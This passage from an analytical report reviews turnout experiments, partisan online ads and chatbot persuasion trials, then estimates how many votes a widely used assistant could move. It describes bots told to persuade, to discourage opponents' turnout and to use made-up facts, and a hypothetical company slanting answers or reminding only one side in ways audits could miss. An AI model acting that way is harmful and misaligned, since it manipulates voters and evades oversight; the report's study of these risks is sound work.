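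Milder versions had much smaller effects in other elections. VoteAmerica's *2017 Alabama special election SMS and direct mail mobilization* reports that social-pressure mail raised turnout among African-American voters by 1.1 points in that year's US Senate contest. In Wisconsin's 2023 Supreme Court race, letters to people with a baseline turnout of 33% raised turnout by 0.6 points, according to Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*. Letters to people with a baseline of 69% raised it by 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The two groups also received different letters, so baseline turnout may not explain the whole gap. Vote Forward's explanation was that heavy spending and news coverage had already mobilised many of these voters.

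Turnout is even harder to raise in presidential elections. In 2020 VoteAmerica, another voter-mobilisation group, texted 11.9 million people in 18 states up to five times each. Firestone, Lauv and colleagues, in *VoteAmerica's November 2020 cold SMS program encouraging in-person voting*, found no statistically significant effect on turnout, overall or among unlikely voters. They noted that turnout was historically high and that many other groups were texting the same people.

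That result is weaker evidence than the number of texts suggests, because VoteAmerica held back only 132,327 people as a control group. With a group that size, the standard error is about 0.14 points, so the trial had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 points. The result still makes an effect much above half a point unlikely. Most of the texts also promoted early voting, the approach that had failed in 2018.

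The effect of a vote reminder may depend more on whether the recipient knows the sender personally than on any feature of the message. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* describes a 2018 trial of an app that people used to text friends they had chosen, and contrasts its results with the small effects of mass texting. An AI assistant is neither a friend nor a stranger, and no trial has yet shown whether the effect of its reminders would be closer to that of texts from friends or that of mass texts.

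### Effect sizes compared

The table gives average effects on validated turnout, in percentage points. Unless it says otherwise, the recipients had no earlier relationship with the sender.

| Channel | Election | Recipients and sender | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | US midterms, 2018 | Mostly people of colour and unmarried women; Vote.org | +0.25 |
| Text message | US midterms, 2018 | People who had used Vote.org's tools | +0.24 in person; +0.75 in postal states (marginally significant) |
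| Text message | US presidential, 2020 | Low-turnout groups; VoteAmerica | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Text message | European Parliament, Sweden, 2019 | Adults aged 18 to 75; Uppsala University | +0.3 |
| Text message | Local and European, Denmark, 2013 and 2014 | Mostly young voters; researchers | +0.74 (range 0.33 to 1.82) |
| Text message | County, Finland, 2022 | Ages 18 to 29; Ministry of Justice | +0.9 |
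| Text message | Local, Norway, 2015 | Four groups of voters; researchers | +0.96 to +4.58 |
| Text message | US, Dale and Strauss's trial | New registrants who had agreed to a reminder | +3.0 |
| Chatbot | US midterms, 2018 | Resistbot's own users | Positive, smaller than in 2019 |
| Chatbot | US state election, 2019 | Resistbot's own users | +1.8 |
| Ordinary mail | US, high-profile elections | Various | +0.28 |
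| Ordinary mail | US, low-profile elections | Various | +0.46 |
| Social-pressure mail | US Senate special election, Alabama, 2017 | African-American voters | +1.1 |
| Social-pressure mail | Michigan primary, 2006 | Registered voters; researchers | +4.8 to +8.1 |

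## Political advertising that affected the two sides' turnout differently, 2016 and 2020

The reminder trials measured whether a message increased turnout. A message can also raise turnout among one candidate's supporters and lower it among the other's, which changes the margin even if total turnout stays the same. Researchers have looked for this effect in online political ads from the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Outside advertisers chose whom to target in both cases, so neither is an example of a platform favouring one side.

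### The 2020 campaign for Biden

In the eight months before the 2020 election, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The ads ran in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and many were news articles that Acronym paid to promote. Acronym withheld all the ads from a random group of voters. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) used this group to measure the campaign's effect on validated turnout.

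The analysis covers 1,999,282 people, of whom 287,735 were in the control group. Acronym wanted to reach persuadable voters, so it advertised only to people whose Trump support score, estimated by a statistical model, was between 30 and 70 out of 100. Facebook matched 60% of the treatment group to accounts, and the average matched person received 754 ad impressions, or about three a day. An impression is one appearance of an ad on the screen, whether or not the user pays attention to it.

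| Trump support score | People | Effect on turnout (pp) | Standard error (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 (Biden leaners) | 522,918 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 50 | 485,371 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 to 60 | 478,333 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 60 to 70 (Trump leaners) | 512,660 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,999,282 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The average effect is close to zero because the increase among Biden leaners and the decreases in the other groups almost cancel out. An auditor who measured only this average would have concluded that the campaign did nothing. The difference appears only when the analysis separates the two sides' supporters.

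None of the separate estimates is precise. The decrease among Trump leaners is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, and the increase among Biden leaners is borderline statistically significant. The gap between the two groups is 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1.4. The middle groups don't show a steady trend, since estimated turnout fell slightly among people with scores of 40 to 50, who leaned a little towards Biden.

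The timing of the analysis is another reason for caution. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to divide people by party registration, but this information was missing for 72% of them. In December 2020, after seeing data on early voting but before seeing the final turnout data, they decided to use Trump scores instead. The gap was largest in early voting, at 1.0 point in Biden's favour, compared with 0.3 points in Trump's favour for in-person voting. The researchers had a good reason for the change and disclosed it, but a test chosen after seeing part of the outcome is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance, and this result was only just significant (P = 0.036).

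If the estimates for the two outer groups are right, the ads led about 2,100 more Biden-leaning people and 1,500 fewer Trump-leaning people to vote. The margin would have moved by much less than 3,600 votes, because many people in these groups vote for the other candidate. If a score of 35 means a 35% chance of supporting Trump, a hundred extra voters from the Biden-leaning group would add about 30 votes to Biden's margin, and the total shift would be about 1,100 votes. This leaves out anyone the ads persuaded to switch candidates, because the trial had no data on whom people voted for.

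For the same reason, the trial can't show why turnout changed. The ads may have lowered some Trump leaners' opinion of him enough to keep them at home, or they may have raised enthusiasm on one side and lowered it on the other without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

These are intent-to-treat effects. If the ads affected only the 60% whom Facebook matched, the gap among those people was about 1.2 points. The analysis leaves out everyone over 55, because Acronym lost some of its records of who was in the treatment group.

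Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and confirmed the results. They then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies across many combinations of personal traits. It gave larger and statistically significant effects for nearly every group and for the average. Geissler and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the method and do not think it casts doubt on the original findings, but it makes the absence of an average effect less certain. The reanalysis used the same voters as the original trial, so it is not independent confirmation of the partisan gap.

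The trial's *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. The most visible fixes a misplaced word that gave the campaign an audience of "1,993,216 million" people. Another raises Acronym's share of Facebook spending on federal races from 0.67% to 0.68%. Because this share was small, people in the control group could still see plenty of political ads from other organisations.

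### Ads that discouraged voting in 2016

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, bought Facebook ads that urged Black Americans to boycott the election. It targeted them through interest categories such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history". In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) examined who saw such ads and whether those people voted.

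The evidence came from about 13,500 volunteers, recruited to resemble the US voting-age population, who used a tool called EScope for six weeks before the election. EScope detected ads as an ad blocker does, but copied them to a research server instead of hiding them. Of these volunteers, 10,441 also completed a survey about their background and politics. After the election, two outside firms matched the volunteers to the voter files and returned the records without names. Where there was no exact match, the researchers could not tell whether the person had abstained or the record was missing, so they estimated turnout with a statistical model.

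Kim and colleagues identified 59,771 voter-suppression ads, all from sponsors that had not reported their campaigning to the federal election or tax authorities. Their definition covers calls for a boycott, false voting instructions, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side. The last two kinds could change how people vote without reducing turnout.

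The ads were concentrated among non-white people living in minority-majority counties in battleground states. *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, a university news release by Barncard, reports that these people received four times as many of the ads as their white neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as white people in white-majority counties outside the battleground states. The pattern remained after Kim and colleagues adjusted for income, education and party, although the evidence for this combination of race, county and state was only moderately strong (P = 0.04).

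### Whether the ads kept people at home

Turnout was 65.89% among people who saw at least one of the ads and 67.75% in the comparison group, a gap of 1.86 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.5 to 3.2). Barncard describes the exposed group as "1.9 percent less likely" to vote, but this confuses percentage points with percent, and the relative difference is about 2.7%.

Nobody assigned the ads at random, so Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing to make the exposed and unexposed people comparable. This method weights the unexposed people so that, as a group, they resemble the exposed people on a list of traits. For example, if 30% of exposed people but only 20% of unexposed people were non-white, each non-white unexposed person would count as one and a half people, and each white unexposed person as slightly less than one. The method does this for many traits at once while keeping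 the weights as even as possible. Kim and colleagues balanced 35 traits, including race, income, party, ideology and past voting.

Balancing can only correct for traits that the researchers measured. Kim and colleagues point out that people don't choose which ads they see the way they choose which accounts to follow. But advertisers choose whom to target, and they may pick people who were already less likely to vote. Kim told Barncard that the messages were designed for communities that already somewhat distrusted government and elections. People in those communities might not have voted even without the ads, and if the survey did not fully measure their distrust, the researchers would attribute its effect on turnout to the ads.

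Two checks make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out. A sensitivity analysis suggested that a hidden trait would need an implausibly strong influence to explain the whole gap. The other check found no sign that people who saw the ads in 2016 had also been less likely to vote in 2012. That is evidence against a long-standing difference in voting habits, but some of these people could have become disillusioned with politics after 2012.

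The 1.86-point gap is between exposed people and everyone else. When Kim and colleagues compared exposed people only with those who had seen other political ads, turnout was still lower in the exposed group, but not significantly so. They also found no significant difference between exposed people and those who had seen no political ads. These results don't show that the ads were harmless, because real effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. But Petrova (2026) wrote in PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout among specific demographic groups* that the pattern was consistent across the comparison groups, which conflicts with these results.

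The largest figures are for the targeted group, non-white people in the minority counties of battleground states. Turnout was 17.3 points lower among those who saw the ads than among those who did not. This difference is more than twice the effect of even the Michigan letter that showed people their neighbours' voting records, so it is hard to attribute to Facebook ads alone. The subgroup was small, and Kim and colleagues warn that some of their subgroup estimates are imprecise.

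Most news coverage gave a different figure, 14.2 points, and described it inconsistently. In the paper, it is the gap between exposed people in the targeted group and white people who saw no such ads and lived in white-majority counties outside the battleground states. Petrova presents it as the effect of seeing the ads, while The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, describes it as a gap between non-white and white voters in the same states. The figure combines any effect of the ads with differences between the two populations that existed anyway. Nationally, white turnout in 2016 was about 12 points higher than non-white turnout. The 17.3-point figure, though imprecise, is more relevant because it compares people within the same group.

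Kim and colleagues also convert the average effect into 4.7 million lost votes. That is 1.86% of about 250 million people, roughly the entire adult population, so the calculation assumes that every adult saw the ads. Kim and colleagues compare the total with a popular-vote margin of 4.9 million, but Hillary Clinton's lead was about 2.9 million. A realistic total would count only people who saw the ads, and would still require that the ads caused the turnout gap.

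Kim told The Badger Herald that the study was "a smoking gun that closes and ends the discussion", but the paper says that causal inference from observational data is "inherently limited". *Politics in the Facebook Era* used Facebook's daily ad prices to estimate how heavily campaigns targeted different audiences in 2016, and also found that the ads lowered turnout among targeted liberals. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the study has the same weakness, because campaigns chose those audiences too.

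### Randomised trials of online ads

Random assignment avoids selection bias, and most randomised trials of online ads have found no detectable effect on turnout. In Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for six weeks. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week, and their validated turnout was an estimated 0.9 points lower than that of users without the ads (interval −3.2 to +1.3). The estimated effect of keeping the ads was −1.6 points for Democrats and +0.2 for Republicans, neither statistically significant. The paper's table labels these figures as percentage points but prints them as proportions, so they look a hundred times smaller.

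The two results are compatible, because the Meta study's intervals are so wide that it could have missed a partisan gap several times as large as the 0.7 points in Acronym's trial. The ads also had different purposes. Nearly half of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw in the Meta study asked for donations, and most reached supporters of the party that paid for them, whereas Acronym was trying to change the minds of people in the middle.

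Kim and her colleagues found that people who saw ordinary political ads in 2016 were more likely to vote, and took this as a sign that suppression ads had a distinct effect. But in the Meta study, which Kim also co-authored, Allcott and colleagues found that people who had voted in 2016 saw more political ads in 2020, while removing the ads made no detectable difference to turnout. Campaigns may advertise more to regular voters. If so, ordinary ads would be correlated with high turnout without causing it, and suppression ads aimed at disillusioned people could be correlated with low turnout for a similar reason.

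Haenschen (2023), in *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout*, tested issue ads on 871,479 people in Texas before the 2018 midterms. The ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall, though Haenschen found that they might affect it when the message suited the audience and the local contest. As in Acronym's trial, an average near zero may hide effects in particular groups. But researchers who examine many groups will usually find an apparent effect in one by chance, so such findings need testing in a second trial.

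The British experiments in *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* suggest that ads can draw many clicks without a detectable rise in registration. During the 2019 general election, a civic organisation spent about £8,000 on Instagram and Snapchat ads for young people, which brought more than 18,000 clicks. Yet registration was an estimated 0.9 points lower where the ads ran than where they did not. In two trials during the 2021 local elections, the estimated effects were −2 and +0.1 points. None of the three estimates differed significantly from zero, and together they make an increase of more than 2.3 points unlikely. Smaller increases remain possible, and these experiments could not have detected an effect of 0.3 points, which is typical of the text-message trials.

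Aggarwal and colleagues concluded from Acronym's modest results that $150,000 of Russian Facebook ads could not plausibly have decided the 2016 election. Kim and colleagues' data cover many more sponsors, so the two papers disagree less directly than it might seem. Acronym's trial is still the better guide to how much online ads can change turnout, because it assigned the ads at random.

### Why the 2016 ads could be studied at all

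The targeting pattern is the strongest part of the 2016 study because it doesn't depend on whether the ads changed anyone's behaviour. Kim and colleagues could establish it only because their volunteers had been recording ads since September 2016. Facebook later gave Congress the Russian agency's ads and the interest categories they targeted, but those records did not show who saw each ad. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's media brief (2026) on the paper, no other data of this kind existed for the 2016 election.

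EScope also copied every ad, so the researchers didn't have to know in advance which sponsors were suspicious. Some of the sponsors later turned out to be fronts for the Russian agency, and a tool that saved only ads from known political groups would have missed their ads.

An audit of selective reminders would also need a panel of volunteers in place before the election, and the auditor would need to know their politics. It would have to record when people opened the product and saw no reminder, because there is no message to copy when a reminder is withheld. Robert Epstein has used volunteers' recordings to look for selective vote reminders on Google. But panels can miss part of what people see. EScope was a browser extension, so it probably did not record ads in Facebook's phone app, and a similar tool for AI assistants could miss reminders sent as phone notifications.

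## Experiments in which chatbots changed political views

People who question a chatbot want its answer and can argue with it, whereas a political ad interrupts them. Two papers published in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science, measured how far people's views move when the chatbot takes a side. Their results help estimate s, the net share of people whom slanted answers move from one candidate to the other. Other researchers have tested chatbots that inform voters without taking sides, and mostly found that people learned something, with little or no clear change in how they planned to vote.

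### Bots that argued for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or one that favoured Donald Trump. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). They also named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The chatbot received these answers, could search the web, and exchanged three rounds of messages with the participant. After about eight minutes, the participant rated the candidates again.

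Lin and colleagues told these participants that the AI was neutral, and users of a slanted assistant would probably believe the same. According to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, 2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but this doesn't seem to fit the American trial.

Similar trials followed before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table compares people who talked to one candidate's bot with people who talked to the rival's bot. For Canada and Poland, it shows the effects of bots that were free to use facts and personal details.

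| Election | Participants in trial | Difference in preference, points out of 100 (95% interval) | Difference in stated vote for each bot's candidate (pp) | Implied s for one bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | 1.3% |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | 4.6% |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 | 3.9% |

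The last column is calculated from the stated votes. For every 1,000 Americans who talked to the pro-Harris bot instead of the pro-Trump bot, about 31 more said they would vote for Harris and 22 fewer said they would vote for Trump, a difference of 53 votes in the margin. If the two bots were equally effective, each moved the margin by about 26 votes, equivalent to 13 people in 1,000 switching sides. Lin and colleagues planned the analysis of stated votes in advance for Canada but not for the United States.

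David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, gave higher figures. He said about one in 25 respondents in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed their stated vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Rand's figures seem to count everyone who changed, whereas s subtracts people who moved in the opposite direction and gives half weight to those who moved from "undecided" to a candidate.

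The American effect was probably smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. A fourth trial, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, supports this explanation. Among people without extreme views on the proposal, support was 23 points higher after talking to a bot that argued for it than after talking to one that argued against it. Compared with people who talked to a control bot, strong opponents moved 15 points towards the proposal and strong supporters moved 6 points away from it. A presidential race may therefore be among the hardest contests to influence with a chatbot, and a ballot measure or a contest between little-known candidates among the easiest.

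The bots also tried to encourage voting among their candidate's supporters and discourage it among the opponent's, following instructions quoted in the published referee reports, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). In the American trial, each bot raised its own side's self-rated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100 but had no significant effect on the other side's. More than half of the participants had already rated their likelihood at 100, so they could not go higher. In Canada, the bots had no significant effect on their own side's likelihood of voting, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski bot had one.

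### What made a bot persuasive

For the Science paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 policy positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues call these units percentage points, but they measure changes in an average rating, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. The same average could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way.

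The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and other psychological techniques were less effective, and some did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

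Lin and colleagues confirmed that facts mattered by instructing some bots not to use them. This reduced the difference in preference from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Because they assigned the restricted bots at random, this is better evidence than their earlier analysis of the American conversations, in which they looked for correlations between 27 rhetorical strategies and changes in preference. One referee objected that the earlier analysis could not show what caused the changes.

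Training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only 0.6 for leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added 1.6 points.

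Giving the model personal details such as the participant's initial opinion, age or party added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect. In Poland, bots were about as persuasive without personalised arguments as with them, although that comparison was less precise. A company that wanted to help one candidate could therefore give everyone the same slanted answers and lose little of the effect. Because this would not be differential nudging, an auditor who only compared the answers given to different users would miss it. The auditor would also have to compare how the assistant treated the candidates.

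Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself adds much. In their British trial, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message, but the British trial was much larger and so better able to detect a difference. Its written message still moved opinion by 6.1 points, so one slanted answer could substantially affect someone who never asks a follow-up question.

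### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the models' claims in the British trials to be accurate. Changes that made the models more persuasive tended to lower this share. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on providing information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. With that combination, about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

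The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and probably don't explain why people were persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the trials, after accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. If errors don't explain the persuasion, an assistant could move opinion with accurate facts that all favour one side, and an audit that checked only for errors would miss this.

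In Lin and colleagues' trials, bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai (2025), who both refereed the Nature paper, point this out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The instructions to stay factual were the same for both sides, so the difference may come from what the models learned in training.

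### How much of the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, though News Central TV reported that "about half" did. Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after 41 days, and 84% responded. They estimated that 34% of the change in preference remained, or 25% if the effect had disappeared completely in those who did not respond.

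The American estimate is less secure than it looks. Lin and colleagues measured how well each person's change during the conversation predicted the change that remained at the follow-up. This method recovered the right answer in their simulations, but the simulations assumed that people's first ratings were exact. Someone might answer 60 one minute and 65 the next without having changed their mind. If 65 is closer to the person's settled view, it will also be closer to the rating given six weeks later. The method would then indicate persistence even if the bot's effect had vanished.

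Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up avoids this problem but is less precise. The remaining difference in preference was 26% of the original, or about 0.7 points, and was not statistically significant. When asked about their vote, people who had talked to the pro-Harris bot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5), but support for Trump was almost identical in the two groups.

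If about a third of the effect remains six weeks after a conversation, the American value of s falls from 1.3% to about 0.4%. The effect of a conversation the day before the election would fade much less. Each American participant had only one conversation, so the trial can't show whether slanted answers throughout a campaign would have a cumulative effect or merely repeat arguments the user had already heard.

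### Bots designed to inform voters

Most people who ask an assistant about an election are using one that has not been instructed to persuade them, so trials of neutral bots are closer to their situation.

*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) tested a chatbot that answered questions about three California ballot measures in November 2024. The bot drew its answers from the state's official voter guide, which includes arguments for and against each measure. Half of the 1,463 participants used the bot, and half used a web version of the guide. Bot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher on the harder questions, but a week later, without access to either source, the two groups did equally well.

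After the election, the bot users were 2.3 points less likely to say they had voted for president, a difference that chance could explain (95% interval about −5.8 to +1.2). They were 1, 9 and 9 points more likely to report voting "yes" on the three measures. Ash and colleagues conclude that the bot did not change voting decisions, but fewer than 270 people answered about each measure, so each estimate could be wrong by 11 to 13 points in either direction. The trial could therefore have missed an effect as large as those in Canada and Poland. Both groups also received the same information, delivered in different ways, so the trial does not show whether the information itself affected votes.

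Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and her colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party. The largest experiment took place close to the 2024 election. Macdonald (2026), writing for the university, reports that a chatbot improved participants' knowledge of the parties' positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. It had little effect on party preference or voting intention. Sevi suggested that polarisation may have made participants reluctant to side with either party. The bot was also designed to be neutral, so it may have given them no more reason to move towards one party than the other.

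In a Stanford trial, researchers gave some of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas an AI guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and let the rest use whatever source they preferred. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the AI group reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. Some people may have changed their choice because they were better informed. The stronger intention to vote contrasts with the BallotBot result, but Ash and colleagues used a harder test by asking people after the election whether they had voted.

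The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes trials in which 2,858 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. This is reassuring about misinformation, but the institute measured knowledge rather than support for a party. If an assistant gave only the accurate facts that favoured one candidate, its users could do well on such a test and still have a slanted picture.

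The neutral trials found little evidence that using a chatbot in itself pushes voters towards one party, but they can't show how much a slanted commercial assistant would move voters. Such an assistant would answer ordinary questions with facts that favoured one side, without pressing the user to agree. Its effect in a single conversation would probably be larger than a neutral bot's but smaller than that of a bot told to persuade.

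### Why an election would differ from an experiment

Participants in these trials had agreed to take part and were paid. One referee of the Nature paper objected that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. In Britain, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long and demanding political discussions outside a survey. Many users of an assistant will ask only one question about a candidate.

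The experiments also measured ratings and intentions, not votes. Another referee noted that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale will almost certainly vote the same way. Stated votes are a better measure, but participants answered the same question twice within minutes, and some may have changed their answer because they sensed that the conversation was meant to change it. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, since each group would shift towards its own bot's candidate.

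Stated intentions may also exaggerate effects on turnout, as they seem to have done in the simulated Facebook trial. The rise in self-rated likelihood of voting among Americans who talked to a bot promoting their own candidate may therefore overstate any increase in actual voting.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) went beyond stated opinions by asking people to sign real petitions. AI models tried to persuade British participants to sign but did not reveal this aim. A control group discussed neutral topics such as recycling. The paper concludes that chatbots can influence what people do as well as what they think. But signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and people rarely have the lasting loyalty to one side of a petition that they have to a party.

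In an election, friends, news reports and rival campaigns may answer a chatbot's arguments before polling day, whereas participants gave their second rating before they could hear a reply. Bailey and Torres (2025) write in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris bot's effect was about four times that of the average political ad tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison uses the bot's 3.9-point effect on likely Trump voters, which is larger than the 2.9-point difference between the two bots across all participants. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They add that nobody yet knows how persuasive chatbots would be among many competing messages that people can ignore.

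Some differences could make the effect larger in real life. Regular users may trust their own assistant more than an unfamiliar bot in a survey, and may return to it many times during a campaign. They also choose their own questions, so they are more likely to ask about issues they haven't made up their minds about.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot changes turnout by offering it to randomly chosen voters and then checking official voter files, as the Resistbot trial did for a simple reminder. Because ballots are secret, to measure persuasion they would have to offer the chatbot in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results there with those in other precincts. An effect would be visible in the count only if enough people in each of the chosen precincts used the chatbot.

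## How many votes a widely used assistant could move

The trials provide values for e, the effect of a reminder, and s, the net share of people whom slanted answers move. The two margin formulas convert these values into numbers of votes, here for an imaginary state with 7 million eligible voters. Each total estimates what would happen if a company favoured one side, and isn't evidence that any company has done so.

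### Reminding one side's supporters

Suppose that half of the eligible voters, 3.5 million people, use the same assistant, and that they divide evenly between side A and side B. The company reminds all 1.75 million of A's supporters to vote and none of B's. Of every 100 extra voters this produces, 95 vote for A and 5 for B, a net loyalty of 0.9. In the formula for reminders, u is 0.5, a and b are both 0.5, r<sub>A</sub> is 1 and r<sub>B</sub> is 0. The half of the formula that describes side B is therefore zero, which leaves

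ΔM = 7,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × e × 0.9 = 1,575,000 × e

| Effect on turnout (pp) | Where the effect comes from | Extra voters | Votes added to A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Facebook's message without faces, 2010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Vote.org's text messages, 2018 | 4,375 | about 3,900 |
| 0.39 | Facebook's message with faces, 2010 | 6,825 | about 6,100 |
| 1.8 | Resistbot's reminder, 2019 | 31,500 | about 28,000 |

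The best guess for a reminder's effect on turnout in a midterm election is 0.25 points, the effect of Vote.org's texts. Those texts resemble an assistant's reminder more closely than Facebook's message with friends' faces does. Their effect was almost the same (0.24 points) among people who had already used Vote.org's tools and could vote in person, the group most like an assistant's own users. Resistbot's effect was larger (1.8 points), but it was measured in a low-profile election among unusually political users.

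The estimate of zero is imprecise, but it is harder to dismiss because Facebook's message without faces most resembles a plain on-screen notice. In a presidential election the effect may well be below 0.25 points, since VoteAmerica's texts had no detectable effect in 2020. A reasonable range for e is 0 to 0.5 points, or 0 to about 7,900 votes.

### How many people a reminder could reach

Half of eligible voters is a slightly high estimate of one assistant's reach. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used a chatbot of some kind in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports from the same survey that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. If the effect is 0.25 points and users are evenly divided, a selective reminder would move the margin by about 3,500 votes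 in ChatGPT, 1,900 in Gemini, 630 in Grok and 470 in Claude.

Gottfried and colleagues report that ChatGPT use rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44% in 2026, and from 4% to 19% among people aged 65 and over, so a calculation for the 2028 election would probably need a larger u.

The survey counted everyone who ever uses a chatbot, but a reminder inside the product reaches only those who open it in time. About a quarter of adults, or half of all chatbot users, use one daily. If the reminder appeared only on election day, r<sub>A</sub> would be about 0.5 and the shift would fall from 3,900 votes to about 2,000. A reminder that ran for a week would miss far fewer people. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week.

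Even the estimate of 2,000 votes may be too low, because 0.25 points is an average that includes texts sent to doubtful phone numbers. Excluding those numbers and early-voting texts, Vote.org estimated an effect of 0.42 points. Applying that to the half of A's users who open the assistant on election day gives about 3,300 votes.

Assistants currently give voting information when users ask for it, which would reduce the reach much further. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a service that shows ChatGPT users registration rules, deadlines and voting locations on request. In October 2026, about 3% of adults were using chatbots to look for this kind of information. If a company gave it only to A's supporters among that 3%, and it raised their turnout by 0.25 points, the margin would move by about 240 votes. The true effect on these people is unknown. Someone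 who asks where to vote probably already intends to, which leaves less room for an increase, but might stay at home without an answer.

The numbers were also small in 2024. OpenAI (2024) reported that roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses sent people to CanIVote.org, an official site for voting information, in the month before that year's election, or fewer than one response for every 200 adults. To come near the scenario's 3,900 votes, a company would therefore need to send unrequested reminders, which outsiders could notice more easily than a missing link in an answer.

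### Mistakes about users' politics

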